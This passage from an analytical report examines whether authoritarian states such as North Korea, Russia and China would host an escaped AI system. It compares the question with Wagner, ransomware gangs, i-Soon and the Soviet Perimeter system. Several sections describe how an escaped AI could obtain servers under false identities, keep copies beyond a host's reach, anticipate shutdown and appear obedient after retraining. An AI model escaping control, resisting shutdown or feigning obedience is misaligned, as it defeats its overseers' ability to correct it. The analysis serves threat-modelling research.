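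Kim's motives matter more than the country's isolation, and he seems to have little reason to take the risk. Lee reports that supporting Russia's war has brought North Korea an estimated $22 billion since 2022, on top of the stolen cryptocurrency. Challenges to authority inside the country are almost unheard of, according to the Stimson Center report. Kim does fear insiders, and had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed in 2013, but he looks more like the secure ruler in the earlier calculation than the threatened one. An AI could remove little of the danger he faces, so even a small chance that it would turn on him should deter him. That would change if the money stopped or his health failed and rivals began to organise.

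### A system that never enters the country

An AI system could work with North Korea without being hosted there. The country's IT workers already run part of their operation from other countries. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for running a "laptop farm". She kept employers' computers in her home so that North Korean workers abroad appeared to be logging in from the United States. The scheme deceived more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

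The same methods could support an escaped AI. It might have the skill to earn money but no passport or bank account, and North Korea has people with experience faking both. Operators in China or Russia could rent cloud servers for it under false names, or break into companies' machines and run it there.

Whether this counts as hosting depends on what the state knowingly provides. If North Korea pays for the servers, hijacks machines for the system or supplies the identities that keep its accounts open, it is a host, wherever the machines are. If a North Korean hacking unit only buys stolen passwords from an AI agent, the country is just a customer. If the servers were in Shenyang, China would be a host only if its government knew about them and let them run.

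If the AI ran abroad, Kim would not need to smuggle chips, the AI would have no direct route into his domestic networks, and he could deny involvement. But he could no longer end the arrangement by cutting two cables. A cloud company might shut the system down while he still needed it, or keep it running after he wanted it shut down.

Kim might not know about the arrangement. A unit that keeps up to 30% of what it steals has a strong reason to work with any agent that helps it steal more, and to describe that agent to Pyongyang as an obedient tool. The arrangement therefore seems more likely to start with an overseas hacking unit than with Kim. In that case the state would become a host only when someone senior learned the truth and let the work continue. No such case is publicly known.

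### How little outsiders can verify

Researchers know most about what North Korea does outside its borders. Cryptocurrency transactions leave a public record, so separate firms can follow the same stolen money. TRM Labs attributes 85% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea, and its competitor Chainalysis nearly 89%. This close agreement supports the estimated scale of the thefts, though the two firms may share some assumptions about who was responsible.

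Evidence from inside the country is much weaker and comes largely from people who have left. PSCORE's internet research used 24 interviews and a survey of 158 people who left between 2012 and 2022. Global Issues' *DPR Korea* (2025) reports that the UN human rights office interviewed 314 witnesses for a review of conditions since 2014. The Stimson Center report is unusual because it draws on a survey of 100 current residents as well as 40 interviews with escapees. Such witnesses can describe a monitored library or a camera at work, but few are likely to have seen a military computing centre.

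State media show only what the government wants people to see. ABC News published official photographs of the October exhibition in *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* and warned that nobody could verify them independently.

International monitoring has become harder too. The UN panel of experts that tracked violations of sanctions on North Korea ended in April 2024 after a Russian veto. Eleven countries set up a replacement team that October, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The team's October 2025 report covers cryptocurrency thefts and IT workers in detail, but the team has no power to inspect buildings in Pyongyang.

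A small data centre would be easy to hide. Satellites can detect a large new power station or cooling plant, but 64 chips would fit in an ordinary office building. The lack of any sign that North Korea hosts an uncontrolled AI is therefore weak evidence that it does not. Investigators would be more likely to notice thefts by such a system than the machines it ran on, and they might well attribute those thefts to TraderTraitor.

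## Do these rulers tolerate forces they cannot fully command?

Authoritarian governments have often worked with proxies, armed or criminal groups that serve a state's purposes without being fully under its command. *Countering state-sponsored proxies* (Rauta, 2025) lists Libya, Saudi Arabia, Cuba, Pakistan and Iran among the most frequent sponsors of armed proxies, so the practice extends beyond great powers. A proxy costs less than an army, knows the local ground, and lets its sponsor deny involvement and avoid retaliation. In return, the sponsor accepts that the proxy may pursue its own aims.

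Rulers have accepted that bargain many times, and an escaped AI might offer a similar one. But they may have accepted it only because they could end it.

### Why Russia let a private army grow

The Wagner Group began on 1 May 2014 with an agreement between Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who had known Vladimir Putin for decades, and Dmitry Utkin, a former special forces officer. *State, non-state, or chimera?* (Lauder, 2024) reports that Prigozhin paid the bills and dealt with the Kremlin while Utkin commanded the group. Within a month they had about 100 men in eastern Ukraine.

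CSIS's *Not So Private Military and Security Companies* reports that Russian officials approached Prigozhin because they wanted a force that could go wherever Russia had an interest without making a conflict between great powers more likely. Private military companies were illegal in Russia, so Wagner could exist only as long as the state allowed it. Prigozhin denied any link to the group until September 2022, according to GCSP's *State Practice and Policy on the Wagner Group* (2023).

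The law gave Russia a reason to keep its command loose, or at least make it look loose. Armed Groups and International Law's *From Wagner to Africa Corps* (2025) explains that a state is responsible for what a group does if it controls the group. If the group is independent, the state is responsible at most for failing to prevent or punish its crimes. The host of an uncontrolled AI could try the same defence, and its claim to lack control would be true.

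One of Wagner's first jobs was to discipline other proxies. It worked in Ukraine's Luhansk region under a colonel from Russian military intelligence, disarming Cossack militias and assassinating pro-Russian commanders who would not cooperate. Moscow tolerated little disobedience from militias it could easily replace.

Wagner was much harder to replace. In Syria it reportedly received about a quarter of the revenue from the oil, gas and mining sites it captured and guarded. Mali's military government agreed to pay it about $10 million a month. In the Central African Republic it won rights to gold and diamond mines and briefly ran customs on the border with Cameroon. Lauder estimates that the group earned hundreds of millions of dollars for itself and the Russian government. It also recruited 35,000 to 45,000 Russian prisoners to fight in Ukraine, mostly by promising them a pardon after six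 months.

Although Wagner was profitable, it depended heavily on the state. The Russian army supplied its heavy weapons, and after the mutiny Putin said the government had paid it more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Putin could reasonably have thought that a force he armed and paid would not turn on him.

### The mutiny and its aftermath

During the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, Prigozhin began publicly accusing Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from his men. He also filmed himself beside dead fighters. Putin did not comment. Rulers commonly guard against coups by keeping rival forces that distrust each other, so he may have seen some benefit in the feud, though it also embarrassed him.

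The ministry then moved to take control of Wagner. It stopped Wagner's prison recruitment in February 2023. On 10 June it ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Putin supported the order, but Prigozhin refused to comply.

On the night of 23 June, Wagner troops crossed from occupied Ukraine into Russia and seized military buildings in Rostov-on-Don. Prigozhin insisted that he was not challenging Putin and wanted only to remove Shoigu and Gerasimov. A column with tanks and armoured vehicles set off for Moscow and shot down Russian military aircraft, killing more than 20 air force personnel, according to media reports. Putin called the revolt a "stab in the back". The Federal Security Service (FSB) raided Wagner's headquarters in St Petersburg and confiscated more than $47 million. British intelligence sources told The Telegraph that the security services had also threatened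 the families of Wagner's leaders.

Prigozhin stopped the column about 200 kilometres from Moscow, less than a day after the revolt began. Belarus's president, Aleksandr Lukashenko, had brokered a deal under which Russia would drop the criminal charges and Wagner would move to Belarus. Prigozhin was still meeting African politicians in St Petersburg that summer, but on 23 August his plane crashed outside Moscow, killing him and Utkin. The Kremlin denied responsibility, but Lauder cites media reports that blamed Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council.

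The government divided up Wagner's businesses and fighters, and the defence ministry set up the Africa Corps to take over much of its work abroad. The Russia Program (2024) drew on 22 interviews, nine of them with current or former Wagner staff, and found that Russia had struggled to replace the group without losing its flexibility and effectiveness. Russia had regained control of these forces, but they had become somewhat less effective, like the coup-proofed armies in Talmadge's research.

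Both sides of the hosting debate can use this case. Putin let Wagner's ambitious leader build a private army, and tolerated him for months after he became openly insubordinate. But Putin also backed the order that would have ended Wagner's independence, and its leader was dead two months after he rebelled. The more convincing reading is that Putin tolerated Wagner because he believed he could take back control of it. He was right, but he badly misjudged how dangerous it would be to try.

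Prigozhin rebelled when he was about to lose his force, not when it was at its strongest, and a published deadline was a week away. A ruler who planned to use an uncontrolled AI system for a few years and then shut it down would put it in a similar position, and a system that read his ministries' messages would probably learn of the shutdown in advance.

### Russia's terms for ransomware gangs

Ransomware gangs lock and often steal a victim's files, then demand payment. Many of the most successful have worked from Russia under unwritten terms. They leave Russian targets alone, usually spare Russia's close neighbours, and help the security services when asked. In return, the police mostly ignore them, and Russia does not extradite its citizens. The security company Recorded Future called this arrangement a "dark covenant" in 2021.

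Such a force can cause trouble the state did not order. In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which stopped carrying fuel to the US East Coast for several days. The gang said afterwards that it only wanted money. Joe Biden raised ransomware with Putin at their summit the next month.

In January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses at America's request and broken up another gang, REvil. It detained suspects and seized 20 expensive cars and more than 426 million roubles. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and cooperation with the United States collapsed. A Russian court gave four of the men prison terms of four and a half to six years in October 2024. Four others pleaded guilty in 2025 and went free because they had already served their time.

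The raids showed that Russia could reach these men when it wanted something in exchange. They had been safe because the state chose to leave them alone.

Personal ties can strengthen that protection. Maksim Yakubets led Evil Corp, a gang that stole from banks before it moved into ransomware. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, was a former senior FSB officer. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had tasked the group with hacking NATO countries, and that Benderskiy shielded its leading members after the United States sanctioned them in 2019. The marriage protected Yakubets from the police and also gave the security services direct access to his family.

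Recorded Future argued in 2025 that Russia had moved from tolerating the gangs to managing them. It says the authorities arrest people who bring little benefit or too much foreign attention, such as operators of money-laundering services, and spare those with useful intelligence connections. The evidence comes largely from leaked chats, court cases and the pattern of arrests, so outsiders can see who went to jail more easily than who gave the order. Still, such selective arrests are hard to explain if the state lacks the power to stop the gangs.

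### China's contract hackers

China's arrangements with hackers look more like ordinary business. In February 2024, an unknown person published more than 500 files from i-Soon, a company that hacked foreign governments and Chinese dissidents for China's police and intelligence services. The files included price lists, contracts and staff complaints about low pay.

American prosecutors said in a March 2025 indictment that i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The company did some of this work on government orders, but in other cases it chose its own targets and then tried to sell what it had stolen. Prosecutors said it had dealt with at least 43 bureaus of China's police and state security ministries.

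i-Soon picked foreign targets before any official had asked for them, so the Chinese government did not fully command it. But its managers had much less freedom than Prigozhin, because the company needed the government as a customer and the police could arrest them.

Other Chinese contractors have hacked for private profit. In 2020, American prosecutors charged several men linked to the group APT41 with attacks that included thefts from video game companies. One of them operated on nearly the same terms as hackers in Russia. According to the indictment, he told an associate that his connections to state security would protect him unless something very big happened. He had also agreed to avoid targets inside China.

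### What kept these groups governable

These governments controlled their proxies through access to people and property, not through greater skill. Wagner's best units fought as well as some of Russia's elite troops, and the FSB did not need to be better at hacking than REvil to raid its members' homes.

| What the state could reach | Wagner | Ransomware gangs | i-Soon | Escaped AI with copies abroad |
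|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Leaders who returned to Russia | Members living in Russia | Managers and staff | Human helpers, if it has any |
| Families | Reported threats during the mutiny | Relatives in Russia | Relatives in China | None |
| Money | State funding, cash at headquarters | Cars, cash and cryptocurrency | Government contracts | Only accounts the host can find |
| Supplies | Army weapons and aircraft | Few | Few | Chips and electricity at the host's sites |
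| Obstacles to leaving | Sanctions and criminal charges | Arrest warrants abroad | American charges | Few, if another data centre will run it |

A host can ration the AI's computing power, as Russia could ration Wagner's ammunition, and might arrest the people the AI hires. But Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was back in Russia within weeks of his revolt against its army, and he later died in a plane crash there. An AI system would not have to keep its only copy within the host's reach.

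The police in Moscow can hold a hacker, however brilliant, while they work out what he has done. But if an AI has copies elsewhere, the ruler has no equivalent of an arrest. He would have to compete with it at planning and deception, where it may be better than anyone he employs. North Korea's hackers go abroad while their families stay at home, which shows how carefully even a very controlling regime avoids losing its hold over skilled people.

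A government could also use an intermediary. Rauta describes chains in which a sponsor works through another group, as Iran has worked through Hezbollah to support the Houthis in Yemen. A ruler could similarly let a gang or contractor work with an escaped AI and punish the people involved if something went wrong. He would again have hostages, but they could not command the AI either.

### The Soviet machine that waited for the leaders to die

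Militaries have had to decide for decades how much to leave to machines. The Soviet Union faced an extreme case with Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which was built to ensure the country could strike back after an American nuclear attack had killed its leaders.

Accounts differ in detail, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the basic sequence. Officials would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, radiation, shock waves and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they found any, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers would decide whether to send up rockets that transmitted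 launch codes to the missile silos.

Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the transfer of authority but left the final decision to people, so *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) classes it as semiautonomous. Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic version, without the officers, and rejected it, though the testimony is not perfectly clear. Some former officials said that a dead hand was studied and perhaps developed but never deployed, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green could not tell whether these officials meant the automatic version. Several others confirmed that a system of some kind was active.

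In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missile launches with the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the chance of a real attack was about even and reported a malfunction. His judgment stopped a false alarm that a machine programmed to relay every high-confidence warning would have passed on.

The Soviet Union kept its doomsday device, Perimeter, secret, even though such devices are usually meant to frighten the enemy. According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

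Perimeter supports the view that authoritarian governments would refuse to host such an AI, since Soviet leaders kept people in the launch chain even though an officer might hesitate or disobey. It is weaker evidence for the opposite view than its nickname suggests. The system transferred power only once those leaders were presumed dead, so it could not have threatened their hold on office. It also had no goals of its own, so the danger was that it would follow its rules in the wrong circumstances. An AI agent might understand the circumstances and still pursue a different goal from its owners'.

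### Weapons that do not mutiny

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, argues that all kinds of government have reasons to want military AI. Democracies can use it to put fewer soldiers at risk. Autocracies do not trust their own people, so they gain from handing some military decisions to algorithms and relying less on humans to fight. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) adds that a ruler does not have to worry that an autonomous weapon will withdraw its support or ask for more pay.

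In other words, machines do not mutiny. Had Wagner's tanks answered only to Putin, they would not have driven towards Moscow.

The argument also applies to nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. They expect countries to accept riskier automation when they doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike. A secure government can wait for a reliable system. Threatened and secure rulers differed in the same way in the earlier calculation.

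But a ruler buys these weapons because they obey, which an AI with its own aims would not do. Horowitz's argument is a good reason to expect autocrats to buy a lot of military AI, but it counts against their accepting a system they already know will not obey.

However, it makes an unknowing mistake more likely, because a ruler who turns to machines out of distrust for people may trust the machines too much. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defences shot down two friendly aircraft after accepting their automated system's output, although people still had the final say over firing. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview with Horowitz, generals who rely too heavily on their dashboards are a bigger worry than killer drones.

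Soviet leaders had a similar experience with VRYAN, a computer program the KGB built to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when a pre-emptive strike would be necessary. It could not launch a strike itself, but it influenced the leaders who would decide whether to. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that matched what the leadership already feared, so the program's assessments made those fears worse.

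### Doubts in the Chinese army

Chinese military writers want AI to speed up command, but many doubt that it should take command. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of their articles in a 2024 study. The writers worried that AI systems would be unreliable in battle, that enemies could deceive them, and that they might escalate a conflict before commanders could react. PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper, has argued that AI should support human commanders, not replace them.

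Some of these objections are technical, so better systems could weaken them, but others are political. The Chinese army belongs to the Communist Party, and its units traditionally pair a military commander with a political commissar who looks after the party's interests. Both officers would need authority over an AI that issued orders by itself, or the party would lose a check it has relied on for nearly a century.

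But the army's leaders also distrust their own officers' abilities. They have complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation or make decisions under pressure, so a machine that can do both is attractive. Horowitz and colleagues think Chinese officials may be prone to over-trust AI, because official writing describes it as a decisive advantage and victory as a matter of scientific planning. They also report that Chinese officials fear missing a real surprise attack more than they fear a false alarm. A commander with that fear has a reason to accept a fast system that is sometimes wrong.

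The published doubts are therefore evidence of reluctance, but mostly of reluctance to use unreliable tools. Officers writing in military journals have no reason to discuss what the party's leaders would do with a reliable AI adviser that had its own aims, and would be unwise to try.

### Agents that states might deploy and then lose

Governments may soon have to decide whether to tolerate forces they cannot fully command in cyber operations. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* summarises the 2026 IAPS study of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. By the study's definition, such an agent can at least match ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation.

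States have reasons to want such agents. Skilled hackers are scarce, and Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as Russia used up what it had prepared. One deployment of agents could do the work of an organisation. States have already started to experiment with them. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty targets, and the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work.

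The qualities that make these agents useful would also make them hard to recall. An agent built to survive in a hostile network has to avoid detection and recover when defenders shut part of it down. To recall it, its own operators might have to overcome the same defences. A reliable off switch would help, but an enemy who found it could use it too. A government might therefore weaken its own control to stop a rival from taking over.

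According to the study, some states are likely to deploy such agents even if they cannot fully predict them, because a crisis or a competitor overrides their caution or because the agents can do things that nothing else can. Contractors may be even more careless. This is the strongest argument that a government could end up with an uncontrolled AI system, since it requires no unusual ruler or offer from a fugitive AI, only a series of decisions that each look like a normal purchase of a risky weapon. It does not show that the government would keep the agent after losing control of it, though the government would be tempted to leave it alone if it was still damaging an enemy.

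The study also covers an escaped agent seeking protection. According to the study, weak states would be the easiest to approach, and the arrangement would resemble that of the scam compounds in Myanmar, which pay local militias for protection from the law. Such an agent could bargain with a corrupt official or militia leader without dealing with the head of state. A stronger government could offer more, including military protection, but would also be more likely to see the danger of betrayal or foreign attack. The study treats pariah states, such as North Korea, as an exception.

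Myanmar also shows that such shelter can end when a much stronger neighbour decides that the business is hurting it. Families in the border region of Kokang ran scam compounds for years under the protection of a militia allied with the army. After the compounds had cheated and held large numbers of Chinese citizens, Beijing issued arrest warrants in late 2023 and did little to stop a rebel offensive that overran the area. Myanmar handed over leading members of the families, and China later executed some of them.

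An escaped agent would face another problem that a scam boss does not. The study points out that a major power might prefer to seize or copy the agent instead of making a deal with it. Russia could not copy Prigozhin, so it had to tolerate him or do without him. If Russian or Chinese engineers obtained an AI system's weights, they could try to retrain a copy until it obeyed. If that worked, the original would have nothing left to offer. The retrained copy might only appear obedient, but a ruler who wants the AI's abilities without having to bargain with it would probably try this first.
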